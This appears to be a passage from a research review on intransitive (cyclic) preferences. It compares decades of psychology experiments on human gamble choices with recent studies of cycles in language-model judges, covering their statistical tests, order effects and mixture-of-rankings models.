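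Their method does filter the data in another way, by training on only the 15% or so of available pairs with the largest gaps in the training signal. The researchers compare this to leaving out pairs on which the judge was unsure. Removing close calls could also explain part of the benefit of deleting cycles, since cycles are more common among closely matched responses.

Bad labels can make a judge less consistent. In the SAGE tests, JudgeLRM-3B, a model trained to judge responses, had a mismatch rate of 75.7% on the hard set, compared with 68.7% for the model it was built from. The researchers suspect its training data. In one example, someone asks whether eating too many eggs causes diarrhea. The answer "no" gets a score of 2, while a list of mostly unrelated questions gets 4. Removing labels like these would help, but a filter that checks only for cycles could miss them, because consistently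 bad labels can still form a ranking.

Researchers could find out what a filter removes by asking people to judge the discarded comparisons again. If the labels were mistakes, people should reliably reverse at least one verdict in each cycle. If the responses were nearly tied, people should split about evenly. If the cycle was a real tradeoff that people share, they should confirm all three verdicts.

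Yu and colleagues had people judge some of the discarded comparisons. People agreed less with one another, and with the model, on these than on the comparisons the filter kept. We would expect this from near-ties, but people could also disagree because they weigh the same qualities differently. Asking each person to judge all three pairs more than once would help separate these explanations.

Researchers could also delete an equal number of comparisons that are just as close but are not part of a cycle. If this improved the trained judge as much as deleting cycles did, the benefit would come from removing close comparisons. If deleting cycles helped more, the cycles would be harming training, but they could still be either errors or tradeoffs that a single ranking cannot represent.

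## How have psychologists told real human intransitivity from error?

People's preferences can form cycles too, and psychologists have argued for more than 50 years about whether those cycles are real. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) describe the problem of telling true violations of transitivity from random errors, which researchers studying AI judges also face. Most of the experiments use simple gambles, because a researcher can control exactly how two gambles differ and ask the same person about them many times.

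### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles on purpose, using five gambles that each paid one prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

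Each gamble's card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as a black slice of a disc. The slices for neighboring gambles, such as A and B, differ by 15 degrees. Someone using the threshold rule described earlier would ignore this small difference and choose the larger prize, preferring A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. But the slices for A and E differ by 60 degrees, which is hard to ignore, so the same person would choose E over A.

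Eighteen Harvard students came to a preliminary session, and Tversky invited back the eight whose choices leaned this way. They compared every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

The table shows how often one participant chose the gamble with the larger prize.

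| Distance between the gambles | Example | Chose the larger prize |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One step | A and B | 81% |
| Two steps | A and C | 65% |
| Three steps | A and D | 43% |
| Four steps | A and E | 15% |

One participant usually chose each gamble over the next one on the list, but chose E over A 85% of the time. Six of the eight participants had cycles in their majority choices, all in the direction Tversky predicted.

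The cycles depended on small differences between the gambles. Tversky gave 36 other students a short version of the test, and 13 of them showed the pattern with the original gambles. Only 6 did when the slices of neighboring gambles differed by twice as much, and 8 did when the prizes differed by 10 cents instead of 25.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky again screened participants, keeping 15 of 36, and chose the scores to suit each person's apparent threshold. Cycles made up 30.7% of triples, more than the 25% that coin-flipping would produce. The threshold rule predicted 30.2%, and the best-fitting choice probabilities that contained no majority cycle predicted 19.9%. However, Tversky told the students that intellectual ability mattered most and that the scores might not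 be perfectly reliable, which comes close to telling them to ignore small differences in the intellectual ability score.

Screening does not undermine the finding that particular people had cycles, because the main experiments used new choices. But it does mean we can't use the results to estimate how common cycles are in general.

Researchers also disagree about how many of the eight gamblers really violated weak stochastic transitivity. Tversky's test rejected it for five. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne showed that the test used a distribution that doesn't apply to a rule made of inequalities, such as "at least 50%", and they found only one significant violation. Someone who is indifferent between two gambles has a true choice rate of exactly 50%, so their observed rate will often fall below 50% by chance.

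*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) used more accurate methods and found three significant violations. It also reports a 2014 Bayesian analysis that found strong evidence of violations by six people. Counts of how many of the same eight people violated transitivity range from one to six because 20 choices per pair leave a lot of room for chance.

All these tests check only whether the choice probabilities break a rule. As Tversky pointed out, they don't account for the violations appearing where the threshold rule predicted them. The steady decline in the table above is evidence of structure that these tests don't measure.

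### A person with several rankings

Even a clear majority cycle may not come from a cyclic preference. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober imagine a student, Jim, who meets his adviser three times a week. Each time, he offers her two of three places: the alumni center (A), the business library (B) or the coffee shop (C). She picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

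She explains that she always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught. On Mondays she therefore ranks the places ABC, on Wednesdays BCA, and on Fridays CAB. Her ranking is consistent within each day, and the cycle appears only when Jim combines the days. Chawla and colleagues propose the same kind of mixture of orderings for language models.

Such a mixture can produce only some sets of choice probabilities. Consider three statements: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In any ranking they can't all be true, because that would be a cycle, and they can't all be false, because that would be the reverse cycle. Every ranking therefore makes either one or two of them true. If a person draws a ranking at random for each choice, the three probabilities add up to the average number of true statements, so

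1 ≤ p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2

The adviser's total is exactly 2. Someone who chose A over B, B over C and C over A every time would have a total of 3, which no mixture of rankings can produce.

Regenwetter and colleagues contrast her with another student's adviser, who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and C over A 30% of the time. This adviser's majority choices form a ranking of A, then B, then C. But the three probabilities add up to 2.1, so they cannot come from a mixture of rankings. Someone drawing from a set of rankings with the first two probabilities would have to pick A over C at least 80% of the time, and the adviser does so only 70% of the time.

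The limit is therefore not a looser version of weak stochastic transitivity. If all three probabilities were random numbers between 0 and 1, two thirds of the combinations would satisfy the limit, and three quarters would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. With up to five options, a mixture can explain the choice probabilities whenever every triple satisfies the limit.

### Do human choices break the limit?

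Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data and to more than 20 other studies of people and animals. Six of Tversky's eight participants had at least one total outside the limit, but the violation was statistically significant for only one of them. The participant in the table above chose A over C 70% of the time, C over E 60%, and E over A 85%, for a total of 2.15. Each percentage comes from 20 choices, so chance would typically shift the total by about 0.17. The participant with the significant violation had totals as high as 2.35.

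They also examined 107 data sets that combined choices from many people. Twelve fell outside the limit, four of them significantly, which is about what chance would produce. However, combined data can hide many real cycles. If the people with consistent preferences were spread evenly over the six possible rankings, their total would average 1.5, so up to a third of the whole group could have the same firm cycle without pushing the combined total above 2.

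A better test examines each person's choices without screening participants first. Regenwetter and colleagues recruited 18 Illinois students and repeated Tversky's experiment with prizes adjusted for inflation. They added a set of gambles with equal average payouts and another with prizes such as sandwiches and movie rentals. Each student compared every pair in each set 20 times.

Of the resulting 54 sets of choices, only two significantly exceeded the limit. That many false alarms could occur by chance, but both sets came from the same student, which would then be a coincidence.

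The experiment also shows why counting cycles isn't enough to tell intransitivity from error. Each set of choices contained 200 triples, ten in each of 20 rounds. The two sets that significantly exceeded the limit had 29 and 46 cycles, while one that stayed within it had 49. Someone who is nearly indifferent between the options may produce more cycles by chance than someone with one firm cycle in their preferences.

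### What the limit can miss

Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist who also doubts most claims of intransitivity, objected that a person could pass this test while giving cyclic answers in every round. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) gives an example in which someone answers all three questions in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds they choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 they choose the reverse cycle. Each of the three probabilities is 0.66, so the total is 1.98, which is within the limit. This person is almost indistinguishable from Jim's adviser if we look only at the totals.

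They are easy to tell apart if the researcher looks at the answers from each round together. If Jim asked his adviser all three questions on the same day, he would never see a cycle. If he asked each one on a different, randomly chosen day, he would see a cycle a third of the time. The comparison therefore depends on whether people keep the same ranking for a whole round or draw a new one for every choice.

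Regenwetter and colleagues' statistical test assumes that repeated choices are independent. In their data, Birnbaum found that for 15 of the 18 students, rounds close together in time resembled each other more than rounds far apart, which suggests that preferences drifted during the experiment. In *Reply* (2013), Cha, Choi, Regenwetter and colleagues counter that the tests of independence Birnbaum later developed have unknown false-positive rates, and report that the data pass an established test.

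Exceeding the limit doesn't prove that a preference is cyclic either. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) describes a person who always ranks the options A, B, C but makes mistakes. If the error rate is 5% on A–B and on B–C but 25% on A–C, the total is 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15. A person with one ranking exceeds 2 only if the error rate on A–C is greater than the other two error rates combined. That would be strange if errors come from comparing options that are close in value, since A and C are the furthest apart. But it could happen if A and C are hard to compare for some other reason.

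### Estimating true preferences and errors

Birnbaum favors a *true-and-error model*. It assumes that each person's true preferences, which may contain a cycle, stay fixed during a round, and that people sometimes give the wrong answer by accident. Each pair of options has its own error rate, e, and errors on different questions are independent.

To measure the error rate, researchers ask the same question twice. As with repeated verdicts from an AI judge, the two answers disagree with probability 2e(1−e). Once the researchers know e, they can estimate the share of people, s, who truly prefer a particular option. Those people choose it both times unless they make an error, and everyone else chooses it both times only by making two errors:

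share choosing it twice = s(1−e)² + (1−s)e²

In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) asked 327 people about gambles like Tversky's, but with prizes 100 times larger. On one pair, 181 people chose the safer gamble both times, 75 chose the riskier one both times, and 71 switched. The 71 switches imply an error rate of 12%. The safer gamble got 66% of all choices, but the model estimates that 72% of people truly preferred it.

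Only 71 people switched, but about 146 would have if every answer were an independent draw with a 66% chance of favoring the safer gamble. This is strong evidence that answers from different people aren't independent draws from one distribution. But differences between people would produce the same result, so it doesn't show that any one person keeps the same preferences throughout a round.

For triples, the model estimates how common each of the eight possible patterns of true preference is. Six are rankings and two are cycles. Asking about each triple twice makes accidental cycles much easier to separate from real ones. Suppose the error rate is 10% on every pair. Someone with a consistent ranking gives a cycle 9% of the time in one round, but gives the same cycle in both rounds only 0.7% of the time. Someone with a truly cyclic preference gives their true cycle in both rounds 53% of the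 time.

Applying this method to one triple from the 327 people, Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that only 1% had truly cyclic preferences.

### Eleven triples designed to produce cycles

Other gambles have given much higher estimates. Pogrebna and Butler (2018), in *Predictably Intransitive Preferences*, asked 100 people about 11 triples, with two rounds for each. In one triple, each gamble had three equally likely outcomes, in pounds:

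| Gamble | Outcomes | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 15, 15, 3 | 11.00 |
| Y | 10, 10, 10 | 10.00 |
| Z | 27, 5, 5 | 12.33 |

If the gambles are independent, X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. A person who always chose the gamble more likely to pay more would therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, which is a cycle. A judge that counts how many qualities each response wins on is similar, because both rules ignore the size of each win.

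Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, found strong evidence of cycles in three of the 11 triples, but they ran opposite to the predicted direction. In the example above, 26 of the 100 people made the same cycle of choices in both rounds, choosing the certain £10 over X, Z over the certain £10, and X over Z. Nobody showed the predicted cycle in both rounds.

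Mistakes are unlikely to explain why those 26 people gave the same cycle twice. Someone who was sure about two of the pairs and guessed on the third could do so, but would be just as likely to twice give the ranking that differs from the cycle only in the guessed answer. Three rankings differ from the cycle by one answer, and only three people gave any of them in both rounds.

The true-and-error model estimates that 51% of people had this cyclic preference in the example, 34% in a second triple and 38% in a third. The average across all 11 triples was 18%. The 51% figure is the least reliable because the model fits that triple poorly. The model also estimates that 37% of people had the reverse cycle, with a confidence interval from 0% to 52%, even though nobody gave that cycle twice.

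The model may fit poorly partly because some people changed their minds. It assumes that true preferences stay the same, but the number of people giving the common cycle fell from 59 in the first round to 39 in the second. Between the rounds, Pogrebna and Butler had people rank the three gambles, which can't produce a cycle and may have led some people to reconsider.

The reason for the common cycle is also unclear. Birnbaum notes that regret theory, in which people try to avoid missing out on a better result, predicts cycles in the opposite direction from those predicted by a rule of choosing the option more likely to win. But an earlier study that Birnbaum coauthored found that very few people showed either kind of cycle, and its data also conflicted with other predictions of regret theory.

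### Using response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use the speed of each choice to separate preferences from noise. People usually take longer over close decisions and make more mistakes on them. If mistakes caused most cycles, we would expect most cycles to include at least one slow choice. Cycles of only fast choices would be better evidence of a real preference.

They tested this on two existing datasets. In one, 60 people chose between single-prize gambles, comparing each pair 12 times in each of four conditions that varied the time limit and how the gambles appeared on screen. In the other, 30 people in a brain scanner compared each pair of five gambles 20 times, with four seconds per choice.

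Alós-Ferrer and colleagues first counted a pair as fast if the person's average time on it was below their median time for all choices. Of the possible loops, including those of four or five gambles, majority choices formed a cycle in about 21% in the first data set and 15% in the second. Every choice was fast in 54% of the cycles in the first data set and 90% of those in the second. These percentages are hard to interpret without the same figure for choices that formed a ranking, because some people may have been fast on most of these pairs.

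Their main method is stricter. Suppose a person chooses A over B on 12 of 20 occasions. If the choices of B were mostly slow, then whatever deadline we pick, more of the choices made before it will favor A. The researchers then conclude that the person prefers A. But if several of the fastest choices favored B, they draw no conclusion. In symbols, they infer a preference for A if

p(A,B) × F_A(t) ≥ p(B,A) × F_B(t) for every time t,

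where F_A(t) is the share of the choices of A made within time t, and F_B(t) is the same for B. They prove that this condition identifies the preferred option whatever the shape of the noise, as long as the noise averages to zero and stronger preferences produce faster choices.

The method could identify a preference on every pair in 21% of the loops in the first data set and 54% in the second. Of those loops, 19% in the first data set and 14% in the second were cycles. The identified cycles made up only about 4% of all possible loops in the first data set and 6% to 8% in the second. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues treat the identified cycles as a minimum, since some unclassified loops may also be real cycles.

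They conclude that no combination of transitive preferences and noise can explain these cycles, even if a person switches between rankings. But this depends on people deciding faster when their preference is stronger. Jim's adviser picks A over B when her order is ABC or CAB, which both put A one place above B. She picks B over A only when her order is BCA, which puts B two places above A. If larger gaps lead to faster decisions, her less common choices are faster, and the method finds no cycle. But if she decides equally quickly every day, the method identifies a cycle that she doesn't have.

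Fast mistakes would also cause problems, and they seem likely when people have only four seconds to choose. The proof assumes exact probabilities and response times, but the researchers had to estimate both from a limited number of choices.

The most common cycles do have a pattern that random mistakes wouldn't easily explain. In the larger data set, people often gave up $1.27 of the prize for an extra 1/24 chance of winning, then did so again, but preferred the first gamble when they compared it directly with the last. This is the opposite of Tversky's pattern, and it would make sense if people ignored small differences in the prize instead of small differences in the chance of winning. The ten most frequent cycles all came from gambles whose prizes differed in steps of $1.27, not from a set with steps of $3.13 to $4.96.

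### How common are real human cycles?

Estimates of how many people are intransitive over gambles like Tversky's depend heavily on the analysis. Ranyard and colleagues summarize Bayesian studies of four replications, which found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for just over 20% of participants, and against the mixture limit for about a quarter. Both shares are far above Birnbaum and Gutierrez's 1%, but that 1% is the share of people with a true cycle on one triple, whereas a participant in the replications could break a rule on any of ten triples over many repetitions.

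Researchers disagree even when they analyze the same people. The original study of the 30 people in the brain scanner classified 18 as intransitive. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, objected that the study's index of intransitivity didn't come from any model of how people choose. In their reanalysis, models allowing intransitivity best described only seven people. A later analysis by Ranyard and others found that a model with violations of transitivity fitted 14 people well.

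A good fit for one model often doesn't rule out another. Ranyard and colleagues point out that a model with weak stochastic transitivity and one without it both fit the data well for five of the six participants with violations in Tversky's experiment.

The evidence therefore shows only that a minority of people produce repeatable cycles on materials researchers designed to elicit them, usually options that trade one feature against another in small steps. On a few of Pogrebna and Butler's triples, that minority may be a third or more. We can't infer from these experiments how often people would have cycles when comparing ordinary pieces of writing, which differ in many ways at once.

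A repeatable cycle can also be unreasonable. Birnbaum suspects that some of Tversky's cycles were real but came from an illusion that made two slightly different slices of a disc look the same. A person who saw them that way every time would have a true cycle under the true-and-error model, and could choose quickly.

Birnbaum also doubts that people use a threshold rule, because how they weigh two prizes depends on the odds. In one test, people chose between a gamble that paid $4.25 or $3.25 and one that paid $7.25 or $1.25. When both gambles had a 5% chance of paying their larger prize, 95% of people preferred the first. When both had a 95% chance, only 7% did. Someone who compared the gambles one feature at a time would make the same choice in each case, ignoring the chance because it was the same for both gambles.

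None of the participants in Tversky's experiment with college applicants had noticed that their choices were intransitive, and a few firmly denied that they could be. One of them, after seeing the record of their choices, said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But when Tversky explained the threshold rule, the same person called it a reasonable way to choose.

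## Do the same statistical tests find structure in language models' cycles?

Two research groups have applied similar tests to language models and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Chawla and colleagues find that a mixture of rankings predicts models' choices better than a single ranking does. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) find that a mixture of rankings rarely fits.

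### Testing for a single noisy ranking

Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the US city with more people, and the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers showed all 1,225 pairs in each task in both orders and with four wordings, two of which gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian.

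Their test looks for violations of strong stochastic transitivity. A comparator can't violate this rule if it gives each item one score and adds the same amount of random noise to every item. The test has four steps:

1. Calculate each item's average win rate against the other 49 items, and sort the items by it.
2. In every triple, call the items A, B and C from highest average to lowest. If p(A,C) is below the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C), record the shortfall. Otherwise record zero. Then average over all 19,600 triples.
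3. Fit a null model in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the gap between their average win rates, and never falls as the gap grows.
4. Simulate 1,000 datasets from the null model, and count how often the simulated shortfall is as large as the real one.

For example, if p(A,B) is 0.7, p(B,C) is 0.8 and p(A,C) is 0.6, the shortfall is 0.2. Chance produces some shortfalls even when the rule holds, so the simulations show how large an average shortfall to expect from chance alone.

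The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task. The researchers repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order, and the excess remained. The table shows the median excess over the null model in percentage points. The published results omit Qwen 3.6 on isotopes.

| Model | Jokes | Moral dilemmas | Cities | Isotopes |
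| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.4 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.8 | 8.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.8 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.7 | 8.6 | 0.02 | – |

Even Qwen 3.6's excess of 0.02 points on cities is statistically significant. With this many comparisons, the test can detect tiny departures from the null model, so the size of the excess is more informative than its significance.

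The result rules out less than it seems to, because a model with one ranking and no cyclic preference can still break the strong rule. Suppose a model guesses the population of each city afresh for every comparison, and its guesses about A vary much more than its guesses about B and C. Let the average guesses for A, B and C be 2, 1 and 0 on some scale, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 3 for A and 0.3 for the others. A then beats B 63% of the time, B beats C 99% of the time, and A beats C 75% of the time. The strong rule requires A to beat C at least 99% of the time. The shortfall of 24 points comes from the model's greater uncertainty about A.

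### Order and labels

Testing each presentation order separately leaves order effects in place, because a bonus for one position can create a cycle when each pair appears in only one order. Averaging over both orders would remove such a cycle, and Chawla and colleagues' main analysis pools the orders. But it also pools the four wordings, which could produce violations of the strong rule if the model ranked the items differently under each wording. Order effects could therefore explain the violations in the separate-order analysis, and wording differences could explain those in the pooled analysis. To exclude both explanations, the researchers would need to average the two orders within each wording. They describe a way to average over order, but their table of controls covers only the fixed orders.

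The item labels could also produce cycles. The researchers named the items with random letters because models sometimes favor particular letters. But their published procedure draws the two letters once per pair and keeps them for every wording, order and repetition. If a model cannot separate three items and prefers some letters to others, its verdicts will depend on which letters each pair got, and those verdicts could form a cycle that looks completely stable. Drawing new letters for every query would prevent this.

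### Mistakes about cities and isotopes

Questions about populations and half-lives involve no tradeoff, yet the models broke the strong rule on these tasks too. Of the six models with results for both isotopes and jokes, five had a larger excess for isotopes. A large, repeatable departure from a single noisy ranking therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is weighing competing qualities.

Chawla and colleagues call the factual violations "structured confusion" because they cluster around particular items. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, one such item was Denver, the 19th-largest US city. The researchers split the model's choices into several weighted rankings. Two of these, with a combined weight of 41%, put Denver third among the 50 cities, while the ranking with the most weight put it 41st. Triples that included Denver broke the strong rule 13.8% of the time, compared with an average of 5.7%.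 An appendix gives the average for the same model and task as 42%, so the two averages must count violations differently. Qwen 2.5 14B's choices were similarly inconsistent for Louisville.

The Denver example also shows how a model can break the strong rule without a stable cycle. Suppose a model puts Denver third in 41% of its verdicts and 41st in the rest, but always judges Dallas larger than Boston. Dallas and Boston each beat Denver 59% of the time, because both cities rank between those two positions. Since Dallas always beats Boston, the strong rule requires Dallas to beat Denver 100% of the time. The actual rate is 41 points lower, but the majority choices still rank Dallas first, Boston second and Denver third.

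One round of verdicts would still form a cycle whenever Boston beat Denver and Denver beat Dallas. This would happen 24% of the time, almost as often as with coin flips. But more sampling would reveal the majority ranking.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a paper on random choice, explains that the strong rule follows when all variation in choice probabilities comes from the options' positions on one scale. Choices that break the rule therefore can't be explained by such a scale, but they don't necessarily form a majority cycle. If the three probabilities in a triple were random numbers between 0 and 1, 75% of triples would break the strong rule, but only 25% would contain a majority cycle.

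Chawla and colleagues show one majority cycle, in GPT-OSS 20B's moral choices, but don't report how common such cycles are. Their evidence therefore mainly concerns whether a single scale can explain the choices. Failing to find a majority cycle also doesn't establish that a model has none. Most existing tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it, so a model may pass in a small experiment because there are too few data. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) develops a test that can provide positive evidence that the weak rule holds.

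### Splitting the choices into several rankings

To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues fit a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. For each verdict, the comparator picks one of up to five sets of scores, which the researchers call components. Component k has weight π_k. With probability α_k the comparator then flips a fair coin, and otherwise it follows the Bradley–Terry formula with that component's scores:

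p(A,B) = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^−(s_Ak − s_Bk))]

The coin flips allow for comparisons in which the model's response states that its choice is random. The researchers summarize the weights as an effective number of components. Two components with equal weights count as 2, and two with weights of 90% and 10% count as 1.4. An asterisk marks results for which the fitting procedure did not converge properly.

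| Model | Jokes | Moral dilemmas | Cities | Isotopes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1.6* | 4.9 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.5* | 2.4 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.9 | 2.8* | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

On the moral dilemmas, some components look like systems of values. Gemma 4's single component spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. In human choices, a component with 59% of the weight is similar, while another with 26% favors doctors, executives and people who obey the crossing signal. But Gemma 3's components are hard to interpret. For example, one spares a pregnant woman but sacrifices a child in a stroller.

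The number of components does not track the size of the violations. On isotopes, OLMo has one of the largest excesses in the study, at 7.7 points, but only one component. The count rounds to 1.00 in eight combinations of model and task, although all eight have a significant excess within fixed wordings and orders. A single component obeys the strong rule, so the fitted mixture does not explain the violations in those cases. An order effect could explain them, because it can break the rule within each order and largely cancel out when the researchers pool both orders to fit the mixture.

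The researchers also tested whether the extra components improve predictions. They divided the pairs into five groups, fitted the model to four and predicted the choices in the fifth. The mixture predicted choices at least as well as the single-ranking models in most cases. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and isotopes, and small or absent for cities and jokes.

Better predictions on new pairs are good evidence that the mixture captures something real about the choices, but weaker evidence that the language model switches between rankings. An item with unusually noisy scores, like the city in the earlier example, wins some comparisons as if it ranked high and others as if it ranked low. A mixture can reproduce this pattern by placing the item high in one component and low in another. Chawla and colleagues did not compare their mixture with a model of unequal noise, or with one that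 allows true cycles, such as Zhang and colleagues' vector model.

The components might also correspond to different prompts. The researchers fitted the mixture to choices pooled over all four wordings, so one component could represent the model's answers as a comedian and another its answers without a role. Comparing the components' weights across wordings would be a simple way to test this. If the weights differ, a user who always sends the same prompt would see less variety than the mixture suggests.

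### Moral choices, one set at a time

Wasson and colleagues avoided both pooling and sampling noise. They showed five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of bad behavior and asked which behavior was morally worse. The models had to answer 1 or 2 without reasoning first. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of estimating it by asking many times.

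Each description violated one of seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. The researchers made six sets, from most to least severe, so that the seven violations in each would be similarly bad. They showed each model all 21 pairs from each set in both orders, which gave 12 sets of probabilities per model, or 60 in total.

They applied three tests to each set. The weak test checks whether the majority choices form a single ranking. The decisive test requires every choice to follow that ranking with a probability of at least 0.9. The mixture test checks whether some combination of the 5,040 possible rankings reproduces all 21 probabilities. The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets passed each test.

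| Model | One ranking | Decisive ranking | Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All 60 sets | 60% | 13% | 22% |

The 60% pass rate on the weak test is far above chance, although Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models' choices have only partial and unstable structure. Random verdicts on 21 pairs would form a ranking only 0.24% of the time, because a single cycle makes a set fail. In 15 of the 24 sets that failed, only one of the 35 triples formed a cycle. The cycles listed in the paper total 39 among 2,100 triples, or 1.9%.

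One unusually persistent cycle appeared in both GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, in both presentation orders, so a simple preference for one position can't explain it. Both models judged it worse to talk loudly over a mayor's speech than to tell a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog. They judged the insult worse than a former general saying he would never buy an American product, and the general's remark worse than talking over the mayor. The cycle could reflect a tradeoff between respect, kindness and loyalty, but it could also be a near-tie or an error the two models share. The size of the probabilities would help distinguish these explanations.

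### When reversing the order reverses the ranking

Showing the pairs in reverse order changed a model's ranking, or which triples formed cycles, in 26 of 30 cases (87%). This counts any change, even two adjacent items swapping places. In 8 of the 30 cases, the reversal also changed whether the choices formed a ranking at all.

The changes were small for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, which mostly swapped principles that were close together. For the other three models, some rankings almost reversed. In one order, Grok ranked swerving to run over a squirrel as the worst of seven acts and eating pizza off a dead body in a morgue as the second worst. In the other order, it ranked those two as the least bad and canceling a blind date on sight as the worst.

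Physical harm came first or second in all 28 rankings that used the original order or came from GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek. It came in the bottom three in all eight rankings from Grok, Gemini and Llama in the reversed order. A strong order effect could produce this suspiciously neat split, but a model that simply favored one position would reproduce the order in which the researchers listed the principles. It would be a coincidence if that order resembled GPT-5.2's moral ranking.

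A mistake in converting the reversed answers back into principles would also turn these rankings upside down. It would not affect the 60%, 13% and 22% in the table, since an upside-down ranking is still a ranking. It also would not explain all the order effects, because reversing the order still changed 8 of the 12 results for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek. The researchers have published the probabilities, so others can check for such a mistake.

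### How pooling can create a ranking

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the choices looked much more orderly. Four of the five models passed both the weak test and the mixture test, and their rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm first and disloyalty last. Gemini passed the mixture test even though none of its separate sets had.

Averaging over the two presentation orders can hide a violation of the mixture limit. Suppose p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) is 2.4 in one order and 1.4 in the other. The first total exceeds the limit of 2, so no mixture of rankings can produce it, but the average is 1.9, which is within the limit. Averaging cannot create a violation, because an average of mixtures of rankings is also a mixture of rankings.

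The researchers report that the pooled rankings match none of the separate ones. That is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's pooled ranking matches its ranking on the fourth set, in both orders.

Pooling can also create cycles. Llama 4 had at most five cycles in any one set, but 11 of its 35 triples formed cycles after averaging, about as many as coin flips would produce. Averaging sets with opposite preferences leaves many probabilities near 0.5, and small leftover differences then determine which option in each of those pairs counts as preferred.

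### Why the two studies disagree

Pooling choices across conditions pushes the two studies toward opposite conclusions. It makes a mixture of rankings easier to fit but can make a single scale harder to fit, because the average of several consistent rankings can break the strong rule. Chawla and colleagues fit their mixture to pooled choices, while Wasson and colleagues test each set and order separately.

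An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025), supports this explanation. It tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on gambles like Tversky's. The study pooled choices from both presentation orders and compared each of two statistical models of transitive choice with one that allowed any choice probabilities. Only 11 of the 600 comparisons gave substantial evidence against transitivity, and the mixture model usually did better than the other transitive model. But a language model that always chose the first gamble it was shown would also have passed, because pooling the orders would make all its choice probabilities 0.5.

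The studies also measure fit differently, so the same choices can count for a mixture in one study and against it in the other. Suppose A beats B 95% of the time, B beats C 95% of the time, and A beats C 85% of the time. Wasson and colleagues' weak test accepts this as a single ranking. Their mixture test rejects it because the total around the loop is 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.15 = 2.05, above the limit of 2. But a mixture can come within 1.7 percentage points of all three probabilities, while the Bradley–Terry model that fits best by squared error is off by about 15 points on A versus C. Chawla and colleagues' method would favor the mixture.

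The mixture test is so strict that a model can fail it even when its choices almost always follow one ranking. Suppose A beats B and B beats C 99% of the time, and A beats C 95% of the time, so C beats A 5% of the time. The rates for A over B, B over C and C over A then add up to 2.03, but a mixture of rankings can reach at most 2. Llama 4's one decisive set failed in this way, although its choice on every pair matched a single ranking at least 90% of the time. Reporting how far each set lies from the nearest mixture would be more informative than reporting a pass or a fail.

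Reasoning may matter too. Chawla and colleagues included models that reason before answering. Such a model might stress a victim's age in one run and obedience to traffic signals in another, which can naturally produce a mixture of rankings. Wasson and colleagues read the first token before the model has written anything, so they would miss any variety that reasoning introduces.

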